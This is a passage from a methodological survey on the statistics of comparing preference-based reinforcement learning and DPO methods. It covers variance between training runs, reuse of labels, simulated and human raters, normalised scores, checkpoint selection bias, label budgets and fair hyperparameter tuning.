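|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 32.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 32.0 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 200 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 1.5 |

With one training run per method, using ten times as many prompts barely reduces the standard error. Five runs on 200 prompts require as many graded answers as one run on 1,000, and they cut the standard error from 6.0 to 3.4 points. However, they require five times as much training, which is usually the main obstacle.

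An analyst with one run per method can't estimate the run term. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.4+3.2} \approx 1.9$ points, which is correct for comparing those two models but much too small for comparing the methods. If the methods were equal, the usual 5% test would still report a difference about 53% of the time.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) breaks down the variance in benchmark scores for sparse autoencoders, which are tools for splitting a neural network's internal activity into interpretable parts. Its 108 scores per metric came from only 12 training runs (four variants with three seeds each), each scored at nine snapshots during training. On two of the metrics, the choice of variant accounted for 9% and 10% of the variance, and the rest came from seeds and snapshots.

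### How large the run term is

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, estimated the variance between runs after drawing conclusions without it. They were fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek and had compared datasets and training schedules using single runs of each. They then trained one configuration of Alibaba's Qwen model three times, changing only the seed. The model scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a fixed benchmark of 1,000 questions, a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. They conclude that training variance was "roughly twice as large" as the sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points.

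The "twice" may refer to the range, which is 2.3 times 3.4, rather than the standard deviation, which is 1.3 times 3.4. It is not a ratio of variances, despite the word "variance". Kirouane and Petrocheilos don't explain how they obtained ±3.4. If it is the half-width of a 95% interval, the sampling standard deviation is about 1.7 points, so the training standard deviation is 2.5 times as large and the training variance 6.4 times. If ±3.4 is a single standard error, the ratios are 1.3 and 1.7. Anyone putting the result into the formula above should start from the standard deviation of 4.4, not the "twice".

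Even the 4.4 is very uncertain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give it a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. That interval assumes normally distributed scores, and two runs near 76 and one near 69 give little support for this assumption. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also suggest that about one run in three may fail in this way, but one failure in three runs is compatible with any failure rate from 1% to 91%.

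The seed also changed only the starting values of the small set of weights that fine-tuning adjusts and the order of the training data. The data themselves stayed the same, so the estimate leaves out variation from collecting them. The training method was supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, so the figure doesn't transfer to DPO or RLHF.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos dismiss single-run differences in their other results that fall within the 7.7-point range. Their caution is justified, but this threshold is too low. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 4.4 \approx 6.2$ points, so it would have to exceed about 12 points to be significant, even if 4.4 were exactly right.

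Kirouane and Petrocheilos base one of their accuracy results on 15 models. The six trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, and the nine that then went through a second phase with ordinary conversations mixed in averaged 66.7. When they shuffled the models between the two groups, a gap that large appeared with a probability of 0.0008. But the models had learned from different versions of the dataset. When they shuffled only within versions, the probability rose to 0.125, and the lowest value this restricted test could have produced was 0.0625. Three of the six reasoning-only models are also reruns of one configuration, so for a claim that is meant to hold across datasets, they are closer to one observation than to three.

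Two other studies from 2026 describe training variation and test-set variation as similar in size, but both understate training variation. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), on sentence representations for ancient languages, compares standard deviations over three seeds with the half-widths of 95% intervals over test sentences. A half-width is about two standard errors, so if the two figures are equal, the standard deviation from training is about twice the standard error from sampling. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* reports seed standard deviations of 0.62 to 0.97 points and intervals 1.7 to 2.0 points wide. On the same scale, training variation is 1.2 to 2.2 times as large as sampling variation. These estimates are imprecise, but they all suggest that an interval computed from test items alone leaves out the larger source of uncertainty.

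### What a new run has to redraw

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a good definition of a seed for feedback experiments. Their method uses preferences to correct a reward function that a person has written badly. Each seed represents a completely independent run and sets the initial weights, the environment's randomness, the trajectories the simulated rater compares, and the rater's partly random labels.

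The researchers began with three seeds and later ran six more for each of the five methods in their main comparison. In three of the four environments, though, the policy starts from the weights of a reference policy supplied to the method, so the results there also depend on that reference policy, and using a different one would add variation.

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often collect one set and train on it repeatedly. This hides part of the run variance. Suppose that, of the variance of 16 in the worked example, 9 comes from the labels and 7 from the rest of training. If each of five runs has its own set of labels, the variance of a method's average is $16/5 = 3.2$, for a standard error of 1.8 points (ignoring variance from test items). If all five use the same set, the variance is $9 + 7/5 = 10.4$, for a standard error of 3.2 points. But the spread between runs that share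 labels reflects only the 7, so the standard error estimated from it is about 1.2. More runs reduce this estimate further, but the true standard error never falls below 3 because the label variance of 9 remains.

When runs share some of their labels, the spread between runs understates the variance due to the choice of labels. If any two runs shared 80% of their labels, and the effects of individual labels simply added up, the spread would contain only about 20% of that variance.

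An experimenter who has 5,000 human labels and wants to test a budget of 1,000 can avoid overlap by giving each of five runs its own 1,000 labels. The labels still come from the same raters, so the claim is still limited to those raters. A single fixed set is fine when the claim is about that set, for example that one DPO variant makes better use of a particular public dataset than another variant does.

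### When pairing helps

Pairing means that both methods share a source of randomness, so that its effect cancels in the difference between their scores. If the paired scores have equal variance $V$ and correlation $\rho$, the difference has variance $2V(1-\rho)$. Pairing therefore reduces the variance of the difference when the shared randomness moves both scores in the same direction, and increases it when the scores move in opposite directions.

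Test items are the easiest thing to share. A hard prompt is usually hard for both models, so using the same prompts reduces the variance of the difference between their scores. The formula above already assumes shared prompts. If each method's expected score in the example varied across prompts with a variance of 500, using separate sets of 1,000 prompts would raise the item term from 0.4 to 1.0. Sharing prompts takes no extra work, but the gain is small because the run term is 6.4 with five runs per method.

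Collecting five label sets and training both methods once on each can help more. If the labels' effects on the two methods have a correlation of 0.8, the run term falls from 6.4 to 3.5. Using one set for all ten runs is a weaker design. Most of the set's effect still cancels when the methods are compared, but the set may happen to suit A better than B. That advantage would be the same in every run, so it wouldn't show up in the spread between runs. Sharing labels also works only if both methods can learn from the same ones. DPO and its variants can, but PEBBLE chooses its queries as it learns, so two methods of this type soon need labels for different queries.

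Giving two methods the same seed numbers often does little to reduce the variance of a comparison. *Break Step* (2026) notes that simulation researchers drive two systems with the same random draws for this purpose. This works as long as both systems use each draw in the same way. Two reinforcement learning methods started with seed 7 may begin with identical weights and starting positions, but their runs diverge once one of them takes a different action or draws an extra random number. The correlation between their final scores may then be close to zero.

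In that case a paired analysis is slightly worse than an unpaired one. With five runs of each method, a paired 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the difference, while an unpaired one extends 2.31. The paired interval is wider because five differences give a less precise estimate of the spread than ten separate scores. The correlation has to reach about 0.3 before pairing gives a narrower interval on average. Experimenters should decide whether to pair before they see the results, because choosing the narrower interval afterwards raises the false-positive rate.

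Random numbers can also be shared by accident. *Break Step* mentions a reinforcement learning codebase in which parallel copies of the text-generating software received the same stream of random numbers. If separate training runs share randomness this way, they make the method look more consistent than it is, and the experimenter counts more independent runs than there were.

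## Choosing tasks, raters and scores for a label-budget test

Whether method A beats method B at 500 labels may depend on the tasks, on who answers the queries, and on the rule for scoring a finished run. PbRL researchers often take all three from *B-Pref*, a benchmark from PEBBLE's developers, so its strengths and gaps affect much of the literature.

### Four tasks and six simulated raters

*B-Pref* has two locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, Walker and Quadruped, and two robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, Button Press and Sweep Into. PEBBLE gets 500, 1,000 or 2,000 labels on the locomotion tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 on the arm tasks. At five seconds per label, one person would need about 28 hours to give 20,000 labels for a single run. Results at that budget can help compare algorithms, but few people would give that many labels to teach a robot.

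One program produces all six simulated raters. The Oracle is the usual error-free rater, and each of the other five differs from it in one setting, which isolates the effect of a single human failing.

| Rater | Setting changed | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | Always picks the clip with more true reward |
| Stoc | Rationality $\beta = 1$ (Oracle: infinite) | Picks with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it errs more on close pairs |
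| Mistake | Error rate $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Reverses 10% of answers, on easy and hard pairs alike |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Declines to answer if neither clip earned much |
| Equal | Tie threshold above 0 | Calls a tie if the clips earned similar amounts |
| Myopic | Discount $\gamma = 0.9$ (Oracle: 1) | Gives later steps more weight; the last 10 of 50 steps carry about 65% of it |

The thresholds for Skip and Equal are each 10% of what the current agent earns on average over the length of a clip, so they change with the agent's performance. If a Walker agent averages 600 points per 1,000-step episode, it earns about 30 per 50-step clip, and both thresholds are about 3 points. The Equal rater calls a tie when two clips are within 3 points of each other, and the Skip rater skips the pair when neither clip reaches 3.

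The Stoc rater has no such adjustment, so its error rate depends on the size of the task's rewards. It is wrong 27% of the time when two clips differ by one point. Doubling the task's rewards would increase that difference to two points and lower the error rate to 12%. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the share of labels that the noise changed. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), which uses the benchmark's noise scheme, reports 16% and 28% for its two noise levels.

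B-Pref ran PEBBLE and PrefPPO, its PPO version of the 2017 loop, ten times per setting. It summarised each set of runs by the interquartile mean (IQM), which leaves out the top and bottom quarters and so can hide two failures in ten. To make the comparison fairer, both methods used PEBBLE's exploration phase and the same rule for choosing queries. PEBBLE scored higher in most settings, with especially large leads on the arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal raters and often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. On Quadruped, agents learned better from the Equal and Skip raters than from the Oracle's perfect answers, so the Oracle is not always an upper limit on performance.

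### Dividing by a noisy reference

*B-Pref* reports success rates on the arm tasks and normalised return on the locomotion tasks:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\bar S}{\bar G}.$$

Here $\bar S$ is the average true return of the PbRL agents and $\bar G$ is that of agents trained on the true reward. The reference $\bar G$ also comes from a limited number of runs. If the two sets of runs are independent, the relative errors combine approximately as

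$$\frac{\text{SE}(\bar S/\bar G)}{\bar S/\bar G} \approx \sqrt{\left(\frac{\text{SE}(\bar S)}{\bar S}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\text{SE}(\bar G)}{\bar G}\right)^2}.$$

Suppose the PbRL runs average 720 with a standard error of 45, and the reference runs average 900 with a standard error of 80. The normalised return is 0.80, with a standard error of 0.09. An analyst who treats the 900 as exact will report a standard error of 0.05.

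This matters most for claims such as "reaches 80% of true-reward performance". If two methods share a reference, an error in that reference multiplies both scores by the same factor, so it can't change their order. But if PEBBLE is scored relative to SAC and PrefPPO relative to PPO, an error in either reference can change the order. Separate references also change what the scores measure, because a method built on a weak algorithm can score close to 1 by matching a poor reference.

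Rajaram and colleagues had a very noisy reference on a dataset of recorded Hopper behaviour. Agents trained on the true reward averaged 80.8 over eight runs, with a standard deviation of 44.5 across runs and test episodes. DPPO, a rival method trained on human preferences, averaged 108.1, so dividing by the reference average would put DPPO at 134% of true-reward performance. Rajaram and colleagues avoided this by rescaling scores with fixed constants that come with each environment, which is the better choice wherever such constants exist. Where they don't, researchers should divide the averages rather than individual runs, since one failed reference run with a score near zero would produce an enormous ratio.

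### What changes when people supply the labels

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared an Oracle-type rater with a crowd. They used a variant of PEBBLE to train the Control Suite's two-legged walker to stand, walk and run, for 500,000 steps per task. Training included ten feedback rounds, the last at step 190,000. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips, and the majority answer became the label. Each run used 100 labels per round, or 1,000 in total. The scores below are normalised returns averaged over a stretch of training, with ten seeds per condition.

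| Training steps | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0–190,000 | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000–500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 190,000–500,000 | Simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Agents trained on human labels and agents trained on simulated labels performed similarly until the last feedback round. After that, the agents trained on simulated labels did better on all three tasks, with the largest gap on standing (0.96 against 0.61). Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people can no longer guide the agent well once its behaviour is close to the target.

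Another possible explanation is that the scoring rule uses the same reward function that generated the simulated labels. If the crowd's labels taught an agent a slightly different way of standing, it would lose points even if the crowd liked the result. There is a hint of this in the walking task, where the agent trained on human labels ran instead of walking.

The published table puts a number in brackets after each score, and readers could easily take it for the spread between the ten runs. The arithmetic rules this out. For standing with simulated labels, the bracketed figures are 0.19 before step 190,000, 0.03 after it and 0.21 for the whole of training. The first stretch covers 38% of training, so the standard deviation of the runs' overall averages could be at most $0.38 \times 0.19 + 0.62 \times 0.03 \approx 0.09$. If the figures instead describe how scores vary over time, the overall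 value should be

$$\sqrt{0.38 \times 0.19^2 + 0.62 \times 0.03^2 + 0.38 \times 0.62 \times (0.96-0.60)^2} \approx 0.21,$$

which matches. The same calculation reproduces the other five overall figures to within about 0.01. The brackets therefore mostly measure how much the agents improved during training, and they can't serve as error bars for the gap between 0.61 and 0.96. The learning curves do show standard errors between runs.

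Even those standard errors are too small for a claim about human labels in general, because each condition's labels were collected only once. The ten runs drew their 100 labels per round from the same 200 pairs, of which at least 173 were usable, so any two runs shared 50–58% of their labels on average. The spread between runs captures roughly half of the variance from choosing labels within that pool, and none of the variance from the pool itself, which would have contained different clips if the experiment had been repeated. The gap had the same direction on three tasks, which makes pure luck less likely, but its size is uncertain.

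The first feedback round gives a cleaner comparison, since the crowd and the simulated rater judged the same clips. After 20,000 further steps, the agents trained on human labels scored higher than those trained on simulated labels, by 0.66 to 0.54 on standing, 0.87 to 0.69 on walking and 1.01 to 0.96 on running. The 1.01 means that the agent matched SAC trained on the true reward at the same early point. SAC is slow to learn running, so the agent may still have been unable to run. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early advantage to ties, which the crowd often used and the simulated rater never did. The Equal rater's good results on Quadruped fit this explanation.

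The crowd's labels are also unusually clean for human data, because each one combines 50 opinions. A run with 1,000 labels therefore uses 50,000 individual judgements. A study that collects one opinion per pair would use only 1,000 judgements for the same number of labels, and its labels would probably be noisier.

All six simulated raters start from the reward earned within the clip, but people may also judge clips by a different standard. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites earlier evidence that human choices fit regret better, meaning how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best available ones. For example, a car that picks up a coin while driving away from its destination may have earned more reward than one that heads straight there but hasn't arrived when the clip ends, yet many people would prefer the second car. In the paper's experiments, training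 people or rewording the question also shifted their answers. A method can therefore work well with all six simulated raters and still work poorly with people, and its results with people may depend on the instructions they received.

### Whether rankings survive the change of rater

A simulated rater that shifts every method's score equally would still be good enough for ranking them. Metcalf and colleagues tested only one method, so their results can't settle this. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, offer a more direct test. They trained two kinds of reward model, a plain network and a transformer, on simulated labels and on labels from about 100 crowd workers. They then trained agents with three offline algorithms, which learn from recorded behaviour without further access to the simulator. These are the average scores over nine locomotion datasets, with three runs each:

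| Offline algorithm | Labels | Plain network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Simulated | 73.7 | 69.9 |
| IQL | Crowd | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| CQL | Simulated | 50.9 | 52.1 |
| CQL | Crowd | 50.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | Simulated | 74.8 | 63.3 |
| TD3BC | Crowd | 51.9 | 71.8 |

The reward models rank in the same order under crowd and simulated labels with IQL and CQL, but the order reverses with TD3BC. The agreement with IQL and CQL depends heavily on one Hopper dataset. With IQL and crowd labels, the plain network scored 87.1 on that dataset and the transformer 22.7. Without it, the transformer would lead by about 3 points under crowd labels, while the plain network would still lead by about 3 under simulated ones. With CQL, removing it reduces the transformer's lead under crowd labels to a virtual tie. The TD3BC reversal has broader support because the plain network did worse with crowd labels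 on all nine datasets.

Human labels are sometimes an easier test than simulated ones. In the Atari game Breakout, Yuan and colleagues got an average score of 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with simulated labels.

Active query selection, a common way to save labels, needs the same test. In *B-Pref*'s Quadruped experiments, sending the simulated rater the pairs the reward model was least certain about worked better than picking pairs at random. But the Equal rater called more ties on those pairs, so many of them were close, and people may find close pairs harder to judge.

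Papers that include human labels often test them only on the new method. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with simulated labels and 75.5 with human labels, but on one Walker dataset the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8, a drop of about five standard errors over five runs. Without human-label results for the rival methods, readers can't tell whether their scores would have dropped as much.

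A simulated rater is therefore a reasonable tool for developing a method and finding out why it works. But there is little evidence that methods rank the same way with human raters, so a paper that makes claims about human labels needs to test at least one strong baseline on them too.

### Tasks on which the reward hardly matters

A good score is evidence of good reward learning only if a bad reward would have produced a worse score. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, checked this on D4RL, a popular collection of offline datasets. They replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained agents as usual. Then they measured how far performance fell:

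$$\text{drop} = \frac{\text{true-reward score} - \text{best uninformed score}}{\text{true-reward score} - \text{worst uninformed score}}.$$

The uninformed scores come from the zero reward, the constant reward and a random policy. A negative drop counts as zero. Shin and colleagues kept datasets with a drop of about 20% or more.

| Dataset | True reward | Better of zero and constant | Random policy | Drop |
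|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, U-shaped maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
| Maze2D, medium maze | 134.6 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| Merging traffic, random data | 160.3 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 11.0 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| Hopper, medium data | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 18.3 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah, expert data | 467.8 | 511.1 | −285.8 | 0% |

The mazes and the traffic task pass. The last two datasets fail because agents with a constant reward did slightly better than agents with the true one. Offline algorithms tend to stay close to the recorded behaviour, so if that behaviour is already good, copying it is enough. The mazes contain journeys to many different places, so an agent needs the reward to know which destination is right. HalfCheetah with random data is exactly on the threshold, and because each score comes from three runs, repeating the test could put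 it on either side.

Four of the six main datasets that Rajaram and colleagues used to test robustness to wrong labels also appear in Shin and colleagues' results, with drops of 0%, 0%, 1.2% and 16.7%. Shin and colleagues used a different offline algorithm, so their results may not transfer exactly. But a fifth dataset, of Walker behaviour, shows signs of the same problem. When Rajaram and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels given to a rival method, Preference Transformer, the correlation between its learned reward and the true one fell from 0.50 to −0.14, but its agents' score fell only from 110 to 94. A method can look robust on such a dataset because its agents barely need the reward. Adding a constant-reward baseline would show how much the labels contributed to each score.

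Some tasks fail in the opposite way because even the true reward doesn't help. Rajaram and colleagues left out the AntMaze datasets, in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze, because other researchers had found a bug in how the environment sets its goals. With the bug fixed, leading offline algorithms scored below 12 even when trained on the true reward, so a task like this can't show differences between feedback methods.

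Researchers who train agents in a live simulator should also train one without labels. For PEBBLE, this means letting the agent keep only its exploration reward. On any task that ends when the robot falls, they should also try a constant positive reward per step, since this rewards staying upright. The gap between the better baseline's score and the score from training on the true reward is the range in which label-based methods can differ. If that gap is small compared with the spread between runs, researchers will learn little from the task about how the methods compare.

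### Turning a run into a score

Suppose two methods have these success rates at the end of training, in separate runs for each budget (the numbers are invented):

| Labels | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 40% | 50% |
| 500 | 62% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 72% |
| 2,000 | 82% | 74% |

*Final performance* is better for B at 500 labels and for A at 1,000. It is the easiest score to interpret, but it applies only to the budget tested.

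A report of *area under the curve* should state the horizontal axis. Both methods average 65.5% over the four budgets, which doesn't show that their curves cross. Many papers average over training steps instead, as Metcalf and colleagues did. On the standing task, their gap between simulated and human labels is 0.22 over all of training and 0.35 after the last feedback round. As in the UBP2 comparison, an average over steps mainly favors methods that learn fast.

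*Labels to reach a threshold* comes closest to what people mean by feedback efficiency, but it depends heavily on the threshold. If we interpolate linearly between the tested budgets, A needs 477 labels to reach 60% and B needs 406. To reach 70%, A needs 750 and B needs 833. A reaches 80% at about 1,500 labels, and B doesn't reach it within the tested range. An author could truthfully report that B saves 15% of labels or that A saves 10%, so the threshold has to be chosen in advance. A method that doesn't reach the threshold should be reported as "more than 2,000", not dropped from the average. Where a curve is nearly flat, a one-point error in the score can change the estimate by hundreds of labels.

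Researchers can't get this quantity from a single 2,000-label run by checking its score at the 500th label. At that point, the agent has had less training than one that receives only 500 labels and then trains to the end. The query schedule differs too. In *B-Pref*, PEBBLE makes 50, 100 or 200 queries per session on the locomotion tasks, depending on the budget, so the labels always arrive in ten sessions.

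*Best checkpoint* is the highest score at any evaluation during training. Taking a maximum favors lucky evaluations, as Agarwal and colleagues showed for CURL. Rajaram and colleagues explain that the size of this bias depends on whether the maximum is taken before or after averaging. Past papers that gave details often took each run's maximum and then averaged over runs. Rajaram and colleagues instead average the last eight evaluations, average over their eight runs, and then take the maximum.

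Suppose an agent's true success rate stays at 70% throughout training and each of 20 evaluations has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Averaging each run's maximum gives about 89%. Averaging eight runs at each evaluation and then taking the maximum gives about 77%. If each run's score at each of the 20 points is also an average of eight evaluations, the maximum after averaging across runs is about 72%.

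Rajaram and colleagues' rule is therefore a large improvement, but it is still biased upwards. The bias grows with the noise, so it helps erratic methods more than steady ones. This may have put their own method at a disadvantage on the datasets where that method was steadier than the other methods.

Experimenters can avoid the bias in two simple ways. They can choose a checkpoint and then score it again on fresh data, or they can score every run at the same steps. *RLDISCOVER* used the first method after selecting the best of many candidate algorithms, and scores fell on seven of nine tasks. Seven or more falls would happen by chance about 9% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence, though the direction is as expected. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which studies language models trained with faulty automatic graders, used the second method and averaged scores from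 two fixed steps within each run. Its analysis was retrospective, and fixing the steps before training is safer.

### A design that tests several budgets

A label-budget comparison of two PbRL methods could run as follows.

1. *Check the tasks.* Train agents on the true reward, on a constant reward and with no labels. Keep tasks with a large gap between the true reward and the others.
2. *Choose the budgets.* Use pilot runs to find where scores are still climbing, then space the budgets by doubling, for example 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 labels. Leave the pilot runs out of the results.
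3. *Run each budget separately.* Give both methods the same number of simulator steps and the same number of feedback sessions. Afrin and Shihab set a similar rule for DPO experiments, with equal numbers of preference pairs, training steps and judge queries for every method.
4. *Count every question.* Ties, skipped pairs and repeated opinions on one pair all take a rater's time, so they should all count towards the budget.
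5. *Vary the rater.* Run all the budgets with one main simulated rater that makes some errors and can call ties. At a single middle budget, add the Oracle and a rater with a higher error rate.
6. *Test both methods with people.* Use at least one task, give every run its own labels, and assign raters to runs at random so that one careless rater doesn't count against only one method.
7. *Fix the score in advance.* Use the average of the last few scheduled evaluations, rescaled with fixed constants. Name one budget as the main comparison, and report the whole curve and the labels needed to reach a preset threshold beside it.

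With four tasks, four budgets and ten runs per setting, the main rater requires 320 runs. The two extra raters add 160, and the three baselines in the first step add 120. The human test, with five runs of each method at 500 labels, needs 5,000 answers, which is only about seven hours of work at five seconds each.

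## Giving every method the same tuning effort

Even when the tasks, raters and budgets are fixed, researchers still have to choose each method's hyperparameters. These are settings picked before training, such as the learning rate (the size of each update to the network) or $\beta$ in DPO. Researchers usually try several values and keep the best, and they tend to search harder for their own method than for the baseline. This can make the new method look better than the baseline when it isn't. The baseline may score lower than it could because its settings are poor, or the new method's score may be too high because it is the luckiest of many attempts.

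### The luckiest of ten settings

Suppose ten settings of a method are equally good, and an experimenter averages five runs of each. If single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, each average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{5}$. As with CURL's best of ten evaluations, if scores are normally distributed, the best-looking setting lies on average 1.54 of these standard deviations too high, an excess of

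$$\frac{1.54\,\sigma}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.69\,\sigma.$$

With a $\sigma$ of 16 points, the excess is 11 points. An identical method run five times at one setting has no such excess, so the tuned copy scores 11 points higher on average. In a 5% test that ignores the selection, the tuned copy will appear significantly better about 14% of the time, when it should do so 2.5% of the time.

More runs per setting don't change that 14%. With twenty runs each, the excess halves to $0.34\,\sigma$, but so does the standard error of the difference. The $0.69\,\sigma$ is an upper bound because it assumes that all settings are equally good. Real settings rarely are, and if one is far better than the rest, the search finds it and luck adds little.

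The remedy is to retrain the chosen setting with new seeds and report only the new runs. The original five runs scored well partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to the new ones. Two identical methods then get equal scores on average, no matter how many settings were tried for each. In this example, retraining adds five runs to the first fifty.

Patterson and colleagues call this two-stage procedure a reasonable place to start, but object that it discards the search runs and that its interval describes only the chosen setting, which may not be the best one. They propose reusing the search runs by resampling each setting's runs with replacement, recording the highest average, and repeating this many times. This shows how much the tuned score varies, but it doesn't remove the bias. With ten equally good settings and ten runs of each, resampling adds noise that raises the overestimate from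 about $0.49\,\sigma$ to $0.67\,\sigma$. Scoring each winner on the runs left out of its resample would fix this.

A paper can also acknowledge the bias without removing it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that one new variant beat DPO on 64.7% of 224 prompts, and warns that its intervals do not adjust for the selection of settings. The warning is useful, but the paper used a single seed throughout, and readers can't make the adjustment themselves without repeated runs.

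### What each tuning rule supports

The simplest rule is to run every method on its default settings. Patterson and colleagues point out that this compares pieces of software as a user would find them, but gives little information about the underlying algorithms. In their example from Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, a simple new agent seemed much better than DQN until they retuned DQN for the task. Castro recalls a published case in which SimPLe's developers reported that it beat Rainbow on Atari 100k, and another group then showed that a properly tuned Rainbow was significantly stronger.

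Defaults are especially risky for DPO. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes over a grid of learning rates and values of $\beta$. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points, so the best model would win 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. The gain from DPO training was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model worse than it was before DPO. Each setting had only one run, so luck explains some of the gap. But luck alone would produce a gap that large among 16 equally good settings only if single runs had a standard deviation of about 84 Elo points.

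Mahadik and colleagues also found that, for the two largest models, the best settings for one preference dataset were the worst of the nine tested on another. Even on a single dataset, the best settings depended on the measure. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a learning rate of $4\times10^{-7}$ scored best on chat benchmarks, while one five times higher scored best on fixed-answer tests. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same measure to choose settings for every method.

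Some researchers give both methods identical settings. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) trains DPO and a close relative with the settings of a published DPO model, which isolates the effect of changing the loss at those settings. Sharing settings makes less sense for methods that differ more, because the same value can have different effects. In the experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues described below, the best $\beta$ on one model was 0.0003 for some methods and 1.0 for another.

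Equal search budgets support a broader claim: with a search of this size, A does better than B. Patterson and colleagues recommend, as a minimum, trying the same number of settings for each method. If one method has a single setting and another has two, six values of the first can be matched with a three-by-two grid of the others. Papers on DPO often promise a fair comparison and then search unequally:

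- *InCo-DPO* (2025) uses recommended settings for the baseline and searches four learning rates for the new method.
- *Pre-DPO* (2025) tries seven values of $\beta$ for DPO and twelve combinations for SimPO, a popular variant, before tuning the learning rate.
- *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists three values of $\beta$ for DPO and fifteen combinations for its own modified DPO.
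- *AlphaDPO* (2024) lists three values for DPO and 24 combinations for SimPO, along with four learning rates.

Trying every combination in that last search would mean testing 12 settings for DPO and 96 for SimPO. If all the settings were equally good and each had one run, SimPO's best score would beat DPO's by almost $0.9\,\sigma$ on average, through luck alone.

The range of hyperparameter values searched matters as much as the number of values tried. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024) suggests that earlier work underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported weak baselines. It searches learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $8\times10^{-6}$. *SimPO* (2024), whose search several later papers copy, covers $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, so the two ranges overlap only at $10^{-6}$. When the best setting lies at the edge of a range, researchers should extend the range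 before drawing conclusions.

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, offer some guidance on how large a search should be. They trained ten algorithms on recorded behaviour, mostly with about 200 settings per algorithm and dataset. On continuous control tasks, scores improved little after 25 to 50 settings, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. After tuning, IQL also outperformed BCQ, another offline algorithm, reversing their order under published settings, although the two comparisons also used different code.

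In 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, scores varied more between settings than between seeds. This is well above the roughly 60% expected if settings made no difference, a baseline that is high because each setting was run only once and its score includes seed variation too. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. It therefore makes sense to search widely with single runs and then repeat runs for a few promising settings.

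Researchers who test on several tasks must also decide whether to tune on each one. Per-task tuning shows what a method can achieve when its users can tune it too. Using a single setting for all tasks is closer to ordinary use, especially if the researchers choose it on tasks left out of the final comparison. Developers of Atari agents have done this by tuning on five games and testing on the rest.

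Per-task tuning is also much more likely to produce false winners when the chosen settings are not evaluated on fresh runs. Suppose there are four tasks, and ten equally good settings are each run five times on every task. Choosing the best setting separately for each task inflates the average score by $0.69\,\sigma$, and averaging over tasks halves the standard error, so a 5% test would favour the tuned copy about 60% of the time. Choosing the one setting with the best average over the four tasks reduces the inflation to $0.34\,\sigma$ and the false-positive rate to 14%.

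### Labels spent on tuning

In PbRL, a search also uses up labels. An agent that chooses its own queries needs new answers for every setting, so trying ten settings once each with 500 labels costs 5,000 labels before the reported run begins. If the chosen settings then serve $m$ tasks, the real cost per task is

$$500 + \frac{5{,}000}{m}.$$

A method that needs 700 labels per task and no tuning requires fewer labels overall than the tuned method, unless the tuned settings are reused on more than 25 tasks. DPO can use the same training labels for every setting, but any extra human judgements used to choose the best setting count toward its total.

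This cost is easy to miss with simulated raters, which also let researchers choose settings by the true reward. In *IncentRL*, Wu, Kang and Yin (2026) choose how heavily to weight a designer's preferences by training a fresh agent for each candidate weight and measuring its success at the actual task. That works in a simulator with a known goal, but a user with only human labels would have to pay people to judge the candidates.

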